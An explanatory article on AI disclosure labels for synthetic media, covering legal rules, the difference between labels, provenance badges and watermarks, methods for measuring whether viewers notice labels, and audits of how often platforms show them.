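# How interface design decides whether people notice AI disclosure labels

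## What an AI disclosure label is and what must happen for it to work

An AI disclosure label is a visible or audible notice that someone used artificial intelligence to make or alter an image, video, sound recording or text. It can be a caption under a video, a tag beside an account name, a few words in the corner of a picture, or a spoken sentence at the start of an audio clip. The wording differs between services. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) lists "AI Info" on Meta's platforms, "AI-generated" on TikTok and "Altered or synthetic content" on YouTube, among others.

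China began enforcing a requirement for visible labels on AI-generated material on 1 September 2025 (Caixin Global, 2025). In the European Union, a comparable requirement has applied since 2 August 2026 to deepfakes (realistic fakes of people, places or events) and some texts on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The same EU law requires chatbot makers to let people know that they are dealing with a machine, which is a notice about the other party to a conversation rather than about a piece of content. The Commission interprets the law to mean that a label people can easily miss under normal conditions does not comply. Whether people miss a label depends on their screens, eyes and habits, so a company cannot ensure that people notice a label just by adding one.

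### Three kinds of disclosure

Lawmakers and companies use the word "disclosure" for different things. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, examined 42 American bills and laws and the EU's AI Act. Some of these texts use the word for the act of declaring AI use, others for the declared information, and some include signals that no viewer can perceive. A California law separates "manifest" disclosures, which people easily perceive, from "latent" ones, which they do not. China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) make the same distinction between "explicit" and "implicit" labels. "Watermark" causes even more confusion, because people use it both for a logo in the corner of a picture and for a pattern hidden in the pixels.

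For a visible or audible label to work, people only have to notice and understand it. They do not need to click anything or have special software.

A provenance badge is a small on-screen symbol that users can click to see a record of where a file came from and how people edited it. The best-known badge is the "Cr" icon of Content Credentials, a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains how this works. A camera, editing program or AI generator that supports the standard attaches a digitally signed packet of information to the file. The signature allows other software to detect later tampering. A website that also supports the standard reads the packet and shows the icon.

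The badge differs from a label in two ways. It appears on ordinary photographs as well as generated pictures, because the record also covers cameras and editing programs, so its presence alone does not mean that anyone used AI. Viewers also have to click it to see the informative part. C2PA advises interface designers to arrange the information in four levels, from the icon, through a short summary and a detailed history, to a forensic view for investigators. It asks that the icon be persistent enough for people to grow familiar with it but "unobtrusive to the surrounding content". C2PA concedes in its deployment guidance that most of the public does not yet know the standard, and it recommends plain-language text beside the icon. Designers may also put a statement about AI on the first level, next to the icon or in place of it, and the badge then functions as a label.

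A machine-readable mark is a signal in a file that software can read and people cannot. One form is metadata, descriptive information that travels with the file. Another is an invisible watermark, which *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) describes as a deliberately embedded signal, such as a tiny adjustment to pixels, an inaudible change to a sound, or a subtle statistical pattern in text. Metadata can hold a long record, but a screenshot discards it. A watermark is meant to survive screenshots, but it holds little data, and C2PA acknowledges that people can sometimes remove or forge it. Neither mark is itself a disclosure label. Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, cites guidance from the Austrian branch of the advertising body IAB that a machine-readable mark alone does not meet the legal requirement for a visible label on certain advertisements.

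An AI-generated image can carry a mark in its file that viewers never see. In January 2026, just after American forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an X user who goes by Ian Weber asked Google's image generator for a grainy photograph of Maduro held by American troops. The generator added a visible Gemini watermark and SynthID, Google's invisible one. Malay Mail (2026), citing an interview by the news agency AFP, reported that Weber cropped out the visible mark and posted the picture within 20 minutes of the raid's announcement. His account had fewer than 100 followers, but the picture gathered millions of views. PolitiFact found that a single Facebook post containing it had 14,000 shares.

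SynthID was still in many copies. Google's Gemini detected it when PolitiFact submitted the picture, and a Google reverse image search by the British fact-checkers at Full Fact flagged some copies as "made with Google AI". Other copies produced no flag, possibly because someone had cropped, filtered or photographed them. Someone who checked the right copy with the right Google tool could therefore learn where the picture came from, but in a feed it looked like a news photograph. Two days after posting the picture, Weber added a comment under his original post explaining that he had made it with AI. Anyone could read the comment, but according to Malay Mail it drew almost no engagement.

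### Who can attach or show a label

The maker of the AI tool acts first. It can stamp a visible mark into the picture, as Google did with the Gemini watermark, and embed machine-readable marks at the same time. The person who posts the content can then disclose the use of AI. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes the usual ways to do this, such as a switch in the upload form or a disclosure field, and posters can also write "AI" across the picture themselves. Finally, the platform can read marks in the file, take the poster's declaration, run its own detection software, and display a label around the content.

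Viewers get little help in telling these sources apart. TikTok is a partial exception because it uses two different labels, "AI-generated" and "creator labeled as AI-generated". *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of social media platforms, records a tool maker's watermark separately from an icon or text that the user added. It does not count user text that names only a tool, without the letters "AI", because people with little digital experience might not recognise the name.

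A label can easily go missing because the work is split among several parties. Rijo describes four steps in online advertising (creation, declaration, detection and display), each run by a different party. Tool makers also have commercial reasons not to label their output. Fábrega and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if OpenAI watermarked its output. The platform controls everything on the screen except what is already in the pixels, but European law, unlike Chinese law, does not require a platform that merely hosts other people's material to label it.

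### The steps from display to effect

Researchers who study warnings on products and machinery have long had to explain why people ignore notices that are in plain view. The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues explained it with the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a sequence in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The message must then pass through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it can change behaviour. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) presents a version that splits attention into two stages, so that the person must first turn to the warning and then stay with it long enough to take it in. A block at any stage can stop the warning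 from changing behaviour.

The model carries over to AI labels with little change.

| Step | Stage in the model | How an AI label can fail there |
|---|---|---|
| The label appears | Source and channel | The poster declares nothing, and the platform does not read the mark in the file |
| The viewer looks at it | Attention switch | The viewer's eyes stay on the face in the video |
| The viewer reads it | Attention maintenance | The viewer scrolls on after a glance |
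| The viewer understands it | Comprehension and memory | The viewer takes "AI info" for a menu or an advertisement |
| The viewer believes it | Beliefs and attitudes | The viewer has more trust in the friend who shared the picture |
| The viewer acts on it | Motivation and behaviour | The viewer knows the picture is fake and shares it anyway |

Eye-tracking researchers call a brief stop of the eye on one spot a fixation. It usually lasts a few tenths of a second. Viewers take in most visual information during fixations and very little while the eye jumps between them. If a person's eye never stops on a small line of text, they have almost certainly not read it. However, a person can also rest their eyes on a label without reading it, because they are thinking about something else. The noticing rate is the share of people shown a label who saw it, by whatever measure a study states.

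Banner blindness and habituation lower that rate. Banner blindness is the habit of not looking at the parts of a page that usually hold advertising or notices, so people can miss a label placed there even if they have never seen one before. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something a person sees repeatedly. It affects even well-placed labels, so the hundredth "AI-generated" tag of the week draws less attention than the first.

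Wogalter and colleagues call getting noticed and attended to "the first requirements of an effective warning", and the research they review shows that a designer can meet them. In one experiment, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were working with. Those participants had to handle the cabinet, however, whereas a viewer can watch a video without touching or even glancing at its label.

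AI labels also differ from warnings in what they contain. According to Wogalter and colleagues, a good warning has a signal word such as "DANGER", a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and an instruction for avoiding it. A label with the words "AI-generated" has none of these. It describes only how the content was made, and viewers have to work out what follows from that, which may be nothing for an animated cat and a great deal for a faked arrest. The last two rows of the table are therefore much harder to judge for AI labels than for a warning on a bottle of solvent, where the safe behaviour is obvious. The European Commission says one purpose of the European rules is to help people make informed decisions, and by that standard a label has mostly succeeded once viewers understand and believe it. For a legislator who wants fewer people to share deepfakes, the label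 must also change what viewers do.

### Why the weakest step limits the rest

A worked example shows how losses add up along the chain. The figures are illustrative and come from no study. Take 1,000 occasions on which a person meets a post that ought to carry an AI label, and count reading as part of understanding. If 60% of the labels appear, the person has something to see on 600 occasions. If people look at 50% of the labels that appear, 300 remain. If they understand 80% of the labels they look at, 240 remain:

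0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.24

So 24% of the labels inform anyone, although no single step in the example performs disastrously. Disbelief would lower the figure further.

A later step cannot recover people lost at an earlier one, so the final share can never exceed the smallest share in the chain. In the example, the smallest share is the 50% for looking, so half of the labels would inform nobody even if every label were on screen and perfectly worded. Improving the weakest step by a given number of percentage points also raises the result the most. Better wording that raised understanding from 80% to 90% would lift the result from 24% to 27%, whereas a more conspicuous design that raised looking from 50% to 60% would lift it to 28.8%. If only 10% of people looked, the result would be 4.8%, and even perfect wording would raise it only to 6%.

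Meeting a standard that covers only one step doesn't ensure that a label works. Wogalter and colleagues note that an international standard for safety symbols requires at least 67% of the general population to understand them, and an American one requires at least 85%. An AI icon could meet the American threshold and still inform fewer than nine viewers in a hundred if only one in ten noticed it.

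Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one is a share of the people who completed the previous step. Figures from separate studies seldom meet this condition. An experiment that shows participants a label on its own and asks what it means measures understanding among people who were made to look at it. People who would look at the label in a feed without being prompted may be more curious or suspicious than the rest, and may understand it better or worse. The steps also affect one another over time, because a viewer who has read twenty labels and found none useful has less reason to look at the next.

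## How to measure whether a label was noticed

The worked example in the previous section assumed that half of viewers look at a label. Researchers can measure the actual share by tracking people's eye movements, questioning them afterwards or counting what they do on the screen. These methods can give very different noticing rates for the same label, because people can look at a label without reading it, read it and forget it, or remember a label that was never there.

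### Recording where people look

An eye tracker is a camera, usually mounted below the screen, that estimates many times a second where a person is looking. The researcher marks the label as an "area of interest", and software counts the fixations (pauses in the gaze) inside it. The share of participants with at least one fixation there is the most direct measure of noticing, because it does not depend on memory or honest answers.

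Labels are small, and eye trackers make errors of about the same size. *Blending in or standing out?* (2025) tested sponsored posts in an imitation Instagram feed, with participants seated 65 cm from a 24-inch monitor and a tracker accurate to about half a degree. Half a degree covers nearly 6 mm of that screen, or some 20 pixels, which is more than the height of a line of small text. The software can therefore record a look at the account name as a look at the "Sponsored" tag beside it, or the reverse. Drawing a wider boundary around the label recovers looks that the tracker placed just outside it, but also counts people who were reading the next line.

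Researchers must also decide how long the eye has to rest before a pause counts as a fixation. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 experiments that compared gaze in AI-generated and other conditions. One set the minimum at 60 milliseconds and another at 100. A person who looked at a label for 80 milliseconds would count as having noticed it only under the shorter minimum. Fourteen of the 23 gave no numerical thresholds, so nobody can check how much their fixation counts depend on this choice.

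A fixation count also misses people who notice a label out of the corner of their eye. Someone who has seen the same grey tag many times may recognise its shape without looking straight at it.

Time to first fixation is the delay between the label's appearance and the moment the viewer's eyes first stop on it. It matters in a feed because a viewer who scrolls on after two seconds will never see a label that takes three seconds to find. People who never look at the label have no first fixation, so researchers usually leave them out of the average. Suppose 20% of viewers find one design in an average of 0.8 seconds, and 70% find another in an average of 1.5 seconds. The first design has the shorter average time, even though far fewer people saw it. Researchers should report the time together with the share who looked, or count each person who scrolled past without looking at the label as still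 searching when the post left the screen.

Dwell time is the total time the eyes spend inside the area. A short dwell can mean that the viewer recognised a familiar label at once or gave up on it, and a long one can mean interest, confusion or a longer text. Labels that people find equally quickly can still have different dwell times. In *Understanding the impact of perceived emotional valence of eco-labels*, a study of food packaging, people spent less time looking at badges they saw as more positive, but found them as quickly as the others.

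Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, tested AI labels on 60 Chinese high-school students and gave the label its own area of interest. They divided the fixation time by the area's size in pixels, so that a label would not score higher just because it contained more words. Even after this correction, an average doesn't show how many people looked. An average of 0.2 seconds could mean that everyone glanced at the label for 0.2 seconds, or that one person in five read it for a full second and the others never looked at it.

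Time spent on the whole post is a worse guide, because noticing a label can make people leave sooner. In *Blending in or standing out?*, participants who looked early at the advertising disclosure or a button such as "shop now" tended to spend less time on the post's other parts. The team ran 128 tests and reported 31 effects, of which 25 were reductions. With that many tests, a few of the reported effects are probably due to chance.

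### Why a look is not understanding or trust

The review by Resulbegoviq and colleagues covers 778 participants, with a median of 30 per experiment. Most of the experiments compared AI-generated material with human-made or authentic material, such as faces, paintings, subtitles and teachers' feedback. Few tested labels, so the review gives no typical rate at which people notice them. It found no gaze pattern that held across kinds of content. People looked at AI-generated material sometimes for longer and sometimes for less time, and often spread their attention differently over the screen. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to pool their results. Only three measured time to first fixation, so there is little evidence on what catches the eye quickly.

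The reviewers warn against inferring trust, preference or understanding from gaze. Their clearest example compares Arabic television subtitles written by OpenAI's GPT-4o with a professional translator's version. Viewers of the GPT-4o subtitles looked at them more often and for longer than other viewers looked at the translator's, but understood the programme less well. They probably looked longer because the text was harder to follow. A researcher with only the gaze data might have concluded that the AI subtitles were more engaging.

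*Eye-Tracking Analysis of Visual Attention and Preference* reports a similar gap between gaze and preference in advertising. In the study, 39 young adults compared human-made advertisements with AI-generated ones and with human-made ones refined by AI. The AI-generated and AI-refined advertisements both drew more fixations than the purely human ones, but participants preferred only the fully AI-generated ones.

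The same caution applies to a small tag under a video. A viewer who looks at "AI info" for a second and a half may be deciding whether to believe the video or trying to work out what the words mean. The reviewers advise researchers to combine gaze data with other evidence, such as comprehension tests, choices or interviews. For a label, the simplest addition is to ask people afterwards what it said and what they thought it meant.

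Equal gaze does not prove equal understanding either, and what people believe about a picture's origin also affects how they look at it. In one experiment in the review, participants looked longer at paintings they believed were made by humans, whoever had painted them. If people who see a labelled picture inspect it differently from people who see it unlabelled, the label is a likely cause, but differences within either group may come from viewers guessing whether AI made it.

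### A test with true and false labels on faces

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, combined eye tracking with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They wanted to separate the effect of a picture's real origin from the effect of its label. They first had 169 online participants rate generated faces and identified 82 that people reliably took to be AI-generated.

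In the laboratory, 30 participants with an average age of 26 each saw 240 faces, half AI-generated and half photographs of real people. Each face was labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human" or left unlabelled, and some labels were false. The label was a white box in the bottom right corner of the picture, far enough from the centre that participants had to move their eyes to read it. Each face stayed on the screen for four seconds. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that generative AI had helped to make the picture, and how confident they were.

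Labels changed how people examined the faces. AI-generated faces with a label drew about 4% more fixations than those without, but each fixation was about 5% shorter, so total viewing time hardly changed. On photographs of real people, fixations also became shorter, but their number stayed almost the same. The label made no clear difference to the time of the first fixation, as the estimated gap was about 7 milliseconds and the range of plausible values included zero.

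The EEG results are weaker. Researchers average the signal over many pictures to find peaks and dips at typical times after a picture appears. Psychologists associate the N2, which comes after roughly 200 to 350 milliseconds, with registering something unexpected or relevant. It tended to be larger when a face had a label, most clearly when the label was true. The P3, at 300 to 500 milliseconds, is a sign that someone is revising a first interpretation, and it tended to be larger when the label was false. A later response linked to emotional engagement did not differ between conditions. AI-generated and real faces did not produce clearly different brain responses either.

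Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that labels drew early attention and that false labels prompted people to re-evaluate the face. They estimate about a 96% probability that each effect has the stated direction, but both effects were smaller than 0.2 microvolts and both 95% intervals included zero. With 30 participants, the findings are suggestive and need replication.

The experiment does not show how many participants looked at the label or how soon, because the researchers counted fixations over the whole picture, including the label. The "first fixation" was the first one anywhere on the picture. The picture appeared in the middle of the screen, where participants had been looking at a cross a second or two earlier, so that fixation would usually land on the face whatever was in the corner. The unchanged timing therefore does not show whether people found the label quickly or slowly.

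Quick glances at the label and back may account for some of the additional fixations, but they should also have added fixations to the real faces, where the number barely changed. The researchers suggest that participants returned to the AI-generated faces to check them against the label, but acknowledge that their data cannot show this directly. The two sets of pictures also differed in other ways. The photographs had white backgrounds and grey clothing, while the generated faces often had pastel backgrounds and smoothed skin.

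The task also gave participants an unusually strong reason to look at the label, because they had to judge after every face whether AI had made it, and on two-thirds of the faces a label in the corner suggested an answer. They had no other posts to look at and could not scroll away. The results are good evidence that a label can change how people inspect a picture when its origin matters to them, but they provide little evidence about whether someone casually scrolling through a feed would notice the same label.

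To measure whether people noticed a label, researchers have to separate attention to the label from attention to everything around it. In *The Cost of Transparency*, a set of experiments on AI labels in advertising, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) record dwell time separately for the label, the brand and the product, along with time to first fixation.

### Asking people what they saw

Eye tracking is slow and expensive, so most researchers ask people what they noticed. To measure unprompted recall, they ask an open question, such as "What do you remember about this post?", and count the answers that mention the label. Someone who mentions it without help has almost certainly seen it. But recall misses people who saw the label and forgot it, or didn't think it worth mentioning. In *Blending in or standing out?*, many participants struggled to recall what they had done in the feed, even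 though they were interviewed right after browsing, while watching a replay of their own gaze.

To test prompted recognition, researchers ask whether the post had a label, or show several labels and ask participants to pick the right one. This makes it easier for people who saw the label briefly to report it. It also produces false reports, because the question suggests that there was a label. Some people guess, some want to appear attentive, and some infer that there was a label because the picture looked artificial.

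Asking people "Was this made with AI?" measures what they believe about the content, and they can answer correctly without having seen a label. In the pretest for *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement*, a study of TikTok users, 17.3% of participants identified a realistic clip as AI-generated before the researchers had tested any disclosure on it. Advertisements raise the same problem. Participants' explanations of how they had recognised sponsored posts in *Blending in or standing out?* included 178 mentions of how the picture showed the product and 95 of the disclosure.

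Researchers can correct recognition for false claims by putting the same question to a comparison group that saw the post without a label. Call the share who claim to have seen a label L in the labelled group and U in the unlabelled group. The corrected noticing rate is:

(L − U) / (1 − U)

If 63% of the labelled group and 20% of the unlabelled group in a hypothetical study say they saw a label, the estimated share of the labelled group who noticed it is (0.63 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.54, or about 54%. The formula assumes that everyone who noticed the label says yes, and that 20% of those who missed it also say yes. If 54% noticed, 46% did not, and a fifth of those adds about 9 points of false claims, for a total of 63%. Subtracting 20 from 63 would give 43%, which is too low because people who saw the label do not need to guess.

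The formula assumes that people who missed the label guess yes at the same rate as the unlabelled group. This may not hold if the labelled group saw AI labels on other posts, which gives them more reason to guess yes. If 30% of those who missed the label guess yes, instead of 20%, the corrected figure falls to 47%. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing both groups the same feed and removing only the label in question for the unlabelled group. The formula also assumes that everyone who noticed the label says so. If a tenth of them have forgotten it and say no, the true noticing rate is about 61%.

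Small samples add further uncertainty. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 54% in the example runs from about 45% to 63%. A researcher comparing two label designs with groups of that size could easily mistake a chance difference for a real one.

### Why a survey overstates noticing

Researchers who study AI labels often show each participant a single item. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), some participants, chosen at random, first read a short text about ChatGPT and generative AI in news. All participants then read one policy article, with or without an AI label, and answered questions about it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* assigned each participant a post and asked how willing they would be to share, like or comment on it. Researchers call this forced exposure because they choose what participants see and participants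 cannot scroll past it.

This design suits research on how people judge a label, but it overestimates how often they notice one, for several reasons. The post appears alone on the screen. Participants know that questions will follow and that they are being paid to answer, so they read more carefully than they would for their own amusement. If the survey has already mentioned AI, they may be watching for it. They can also take their time, whereas *Blending in or standing out?* cites advertising-industry estimates that people look at the average mobile ad for about two seconds.

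*Blending in or standing out?* tested 152 people with a scrolling feed of 29 posts, eight of them sponsored. Participants were asked to treat the feed as their own, and could scroll, like posts and skip whatever they wanted for up to 1 minute 50 seconds. Anyone who reached the end had spent less than four seconds per post on average. In such a feed, both the next post and the picture beside a label can draw attention away from it.

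The experiment had no forced-exposure group, so it cannot show how large the overstatement is. Labels were still easier to notice in its feed than in daily life, because participants sat in a laboratory at a desktop monitor, knew that a device was recording their eyes, and had no interruptions or notifications.

A noticing rate from a forced-exposure survey is best treated as an upper limit on the rate in a feed. If a third of participants miss a label shown on its own, the design will almost certainly do worse in a feed, and the company can drop it without further testing. A high rate is much less informative, because even a poor design can do well when people have nothing else to look at.

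### Counting taps and reading platform logs

Platforms can observe people on their own phones, without a laboratory, and the simplest measure is the number of taps on the label. A deliberate tap is strong evidence that someone saw the label, but few people have a reason to tap. Someone who understands "AI-generated" already has the information, while someone puzzled by "AI info" may tap to find out what it means. Replacing vague wording with clear wording could therefore reduce taps even if more people notice and understand the label. Taps are more useful for measuring whether people notice a provenance badge, which they are meant to open.

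In a field experiment, a platform shows the label to a random subset of its users and compares their behavior with that of users who don't see it. The platform's logs record actual shares, comments, reports and viewing time, whereas survey participants only state what they would do. Logs can also confirm that the label was on the screen, and for how long, but not that anyone looked at it. When a platform reports "views" of a label, it has usually counted how many times the label was displayed.

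A null result on sharing is hard to interpret without a measure of noticing. If people share labelled and unlabelled videos equally often, they may not have seen the label, or they may have seen it and not minded. A larger label might solve the first problem but not the second. To tell which happened, a platform needs to measure noticing for the same design in the same feed, for example by sending a short recognition question to a random sample of people shown labelled videos and people shown unlabelled ones.

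With a noticing rate, researchers can estimate how much the label changed the people who saw it. The average change over the whole labelled group is a mixture:

average change = noticing rate × change among noticers + (1 − noticing rate) × change among the rest

If a label has no effect on people who miss it, the change among people who notice it is the average change across everyone shown the label, divided by the share who notice it. Suppose a label lowers the share of people who pass on a fake video by 3 percentage points, and 60% of people notice the label. The drop among those who notice is then 3 / 0.60 = 5 points. Statisticians use the same calculation in medical trials where some patients never take the treatment they were offered.

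An error in the noticing rate causes an error in the estimated effect on people who noticed the label. In the recognition example, the uncorrected rate of 63% gives an effect of 4.8 points, while the corrected rate of 54% gives 5.6. Dividing by the noticing rate also increases the uncertainty, so an average change of 3 points, give or take 2, becomes 5 points, give or take more than 3.

The assumption that a label has no effect on people who missed it is usually reasonable in a survey where participants work alone. On a platform, a person who never saw the label may read a comment from someone who did. If this lowers sharing by 1 point among people who missed the label, the drop among people who noticed it is about 4.3 points instead of 5. The calculation also describes only the people who noticed this design. If a more conspicuous label reached the remaining 40%, they might react less, since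 some of them overlooked the first one because they did not care where videos come from.

### Leaving out the people who missed the label

Before analysing their results, some researchers remove participants who did not notice the label. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) removed six of 40 newsreaders for this reason in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*. This makes sense for studying reactions to a label, because a label that someone never read cannot have caused their reaction. But it leaves out much of the evidence on whether the label works, because everyone in the analysed sample noticed it.

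Excluding people who missed the label can also make a label with no effect appear to work. Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 60 careful viewers, 20% of whom would share a certain fake video, and 40 hasty viewers, 40% of whom would share it. One group sees the video with a label that influences no one and that only the careful viewers notice. In the unlabelled group, 28 people share the video (12 careful and 16 hasty). In the labelled group, the researcher removes the 40 people who missed the label, and 20% of the remaining 60 share the video. The label therefore appears to have cut sharing from 28% to 20%.

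The error arises because the researcher filtered only the labelled group for carefulness. They can't apply the same filter to the unlabelled group, because it had no label to notice. Dividing the average change by the noticing rate avoids the problem, because the comparison includes everyone in both groups. In this example both groups share at 28%, so the average change is zero, and dividing it by the noticing rate of 0.60 still gives zero.

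Researchers can safely remove people who fail an attention check if the check comes before the label appears and applies to both groups in the same way. They also normally remove recordings in which the eye tracker failed, although this can exclude many people. In the subtitle experiment, which tracked gaze through webcams, the researchers dropped 25 of 107 participants for poor data. People whose gaze the camera cannot follow may differ from the rest in age, eyesight or equipment, so researchers should report the number removed alongside the noticing rate.

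## Whether the label reaches the screen at all

Researchers measure noticing rates among people whose screens displayed a label. But much AI-made content appears without a visible label, either because the platform found no sign of AI in the file or because it put the label in a description or menu that few viewers open.

### How a file loses its marks

Most AI tools now embed a machine-readable mark in their output. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, researchers used ten popular tools in September 2026 to generate 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable marks. The other two, from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark.

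A file can lose its mark before it leaves the tool's own website. In early 2026 a journalist at The Decoder, a technology news site, right-clicked on a video made with OpenAI's Sora, chose "Save as", and got a copy without Content Credentials. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark. OpenAI appears to have changed this since, because the Sora video the researchers made in its developer playground in September 2026 had credentials.

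The next loss comes at upload, when the platform converts each file into compressed versions for different screens and connection speeds. Metadata sits alongside the picture in the file, so it disappears in the conversion unless the platform copies it across. An invisible watermark is more likely to survive. In the Post's test, all eight platforms removed the Content Credentials from the video. *Drowning in AI Slop* also found that most of the original marks were gone when its test posts were downloaded again, on platforms that allowed it. The exceptions were marks that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools can detect, such as the SynthID watermark.

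The missing metadata matters mainly when someone downloads a video and posts it elsewhere, because the second platform receives only the file. The original platform stores its own label separately. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI signal into downloaded files, though YouTube did so for some. According to Xiong's *The Label Mandate*, Chinese platforms may not remove the metadata during processing, and the national standard requires embedded marks to withstand compression.

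A screenshot discards the metadata, and it includes the platform's label only if the label is on the screen. Even then, the person can crop the label out, as Ian Weber did with the Gemini mark on his picture of Maduro.

### Audits that counted the labels

Several testers have posted AI-made files without declaring that they were AI-made, then counted how many were labeled. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran the first large audit in October 2025 and repeated it in March 2026, reporting the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

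| Audit | Posts | Platforms | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 posts (33%) |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on each platform | Eight major platforms | One of eight, in the description |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | Same five as in October | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
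| *Drowning in AI Slop*, September 2026 | 59 uploads of 17 files | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 uploads (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 |

In October 2025, Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator found that whether a post was labelled depended on the AI tool, the upload device and the platform.

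Labeling appears to have improved further by September, but the audits used different tools, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The September test was also small and used one account per platform, so Instagram's lead over TikTok could easily be chance. Seven of the 36 labels, six on Instagram and one on YouTube, appear to have been visible only in the post's description. Without them, the share falls to 29 of 59, or 49%.

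The same mark can work on one platform and fail on another. In September, Instagram and X labelled both the image and the video from OpenAI, but TikTok labelled neither. TikTok labelled Adobe's video but not its image. All seven uploads from Google's Gemini received a label, but only one of the seven from the Chinese generator Kling did, although Kling had also embedded marks. Results can also change over time. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit but missed the OpenAI video in September.

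Labels fail to appear partly because tools record AI use in different ways. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its own AI site, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind the standard. The Meta image in the September test had an AI tag in its ordinary metadata instead. A platform that checks only for Content Credentials would miss that tag. Platforms also use evidence other than embedded marks, since Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of the Luma files.

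These were easy cases, because the testers left the marks in place. *Drowning in AI Slop* examined more realistic ones, using 500 public posts that other people had uploaded to the same four platforms. Coders identified 43 deepfakes among the posts found with keywords such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half. The coders may also have missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs.

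Posts found through keywords such as "deepfake" and "madewithai" had labels much more often. Their creators were already open about using AI and perhaps less likely to strip the marks. An audit based on AI hashtag searches will therefore overstate how often labels appear on content meant to deceive.

The worked example at the start assumed that 60% of labels appear, which is close to the share in the September upload test. For deepfakes on sensitive topics, 33% is a better estimate. With the other steps unchanged, the share of labels that inform anyone falls from 24% to about 13%.

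### Where the platforms put the label

A platform can apply a label and still leave it out of view. The label positions below for YouTube come from its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (May 2026), those for Meta from a help page as it stood in April 2026, and those for TikTok and X from an inspection for *Drowning in AI Slop* in August 2026. Xiong (2026) describes the Chinese apps, and the LinkedIn entry comes from LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed* (November 2026).

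| Platform | What viewers see without tapping | What they have to open |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | A label directly below the player, or over the picture on Shorts | The expanded description, for unrealistic, animated or slightly altered content |
| Instagram, Facebook and Threads | "AI info" on posts whose files show that AI created them | The options menu, for content that AI only modified |
| TikTok | A label on the post, on phone and web | An explanation of the label, on the phone only |
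| X | "Made with AI" or "Made with Grok Imagine" on the post | Nothing |
| LinkedIn | Content Credentials, if the file still has them | Details in the provenance record |
| Douyin | A semi-transparent notice at the lower left of the video | None described |
| Kuaishou | A notice in the title bar beneath the video | None described |

Labels can also differ between phone and computer. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit using data from June 2025, found that Instagram's labels were missing from its website. They had appeared there by August 2026.

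In 2024, Meta moved some of its AI labels out of sight and into a menu. It had introduced a "Made with AI" label that May, which soon appeared on real photographs that people had retouched with AI features in ordinary editing software. Rijo recounts that photographers complained and that Meta renamed the label "AI info" in July. Retouched photographs and wholly generated pictures still received the same tag beneath the user's name. In September, Meta announced that it would move the tag to the menu at the top right of the post for content that people had only edited with AI. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) described this change as an attempt to make the label less penalising for photographers.

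The change removed a misleading label from many genuine photographs. However, the "modified" category is broad. Meta's help page gives the example of a tool that changes a picture's size or colour, but a person could also use AI to add someone to a real photograph. If the file records that only as a modification, viewers have to open the menu to learn that AI was used.

Meta's own figures suggest that few people will open a post's menu to find an AI label. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Instagram displayed the "AI info" label more than 1 trillion times between 1 and 29 October 2024, and users tapped it or took some other action on it just over 60 million times, or about 6 actions for every 100,000 displays. People may notice a label without tapping it, but if they rarely tap one in front of them, they are unlikely to open a menu on a post that gives no hint of AI.

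YouTube moved in the opposite direction, making its label easier to see. When the Post tested it in October 2025, the disclosure was in the description, where viewers had to click to find it, and it did not mention AI. Since May 2026, YouTube has shown the label for realistic AI content beside or on the video. In the large sample of posts collected for *Drowning in AI Slop* in August 2026, 82% of YouTube's AI labels were visible without a click, compared with 60% of Instagram's and all of those on TikTok and X. The sample included posts uploaded before YouTube's change.

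### Creators' declarations and automatic detection

In the same August sample, creators had applied 42% of the labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. X and YouTube do not show who applied a label, so equivalent figures are not available for them.

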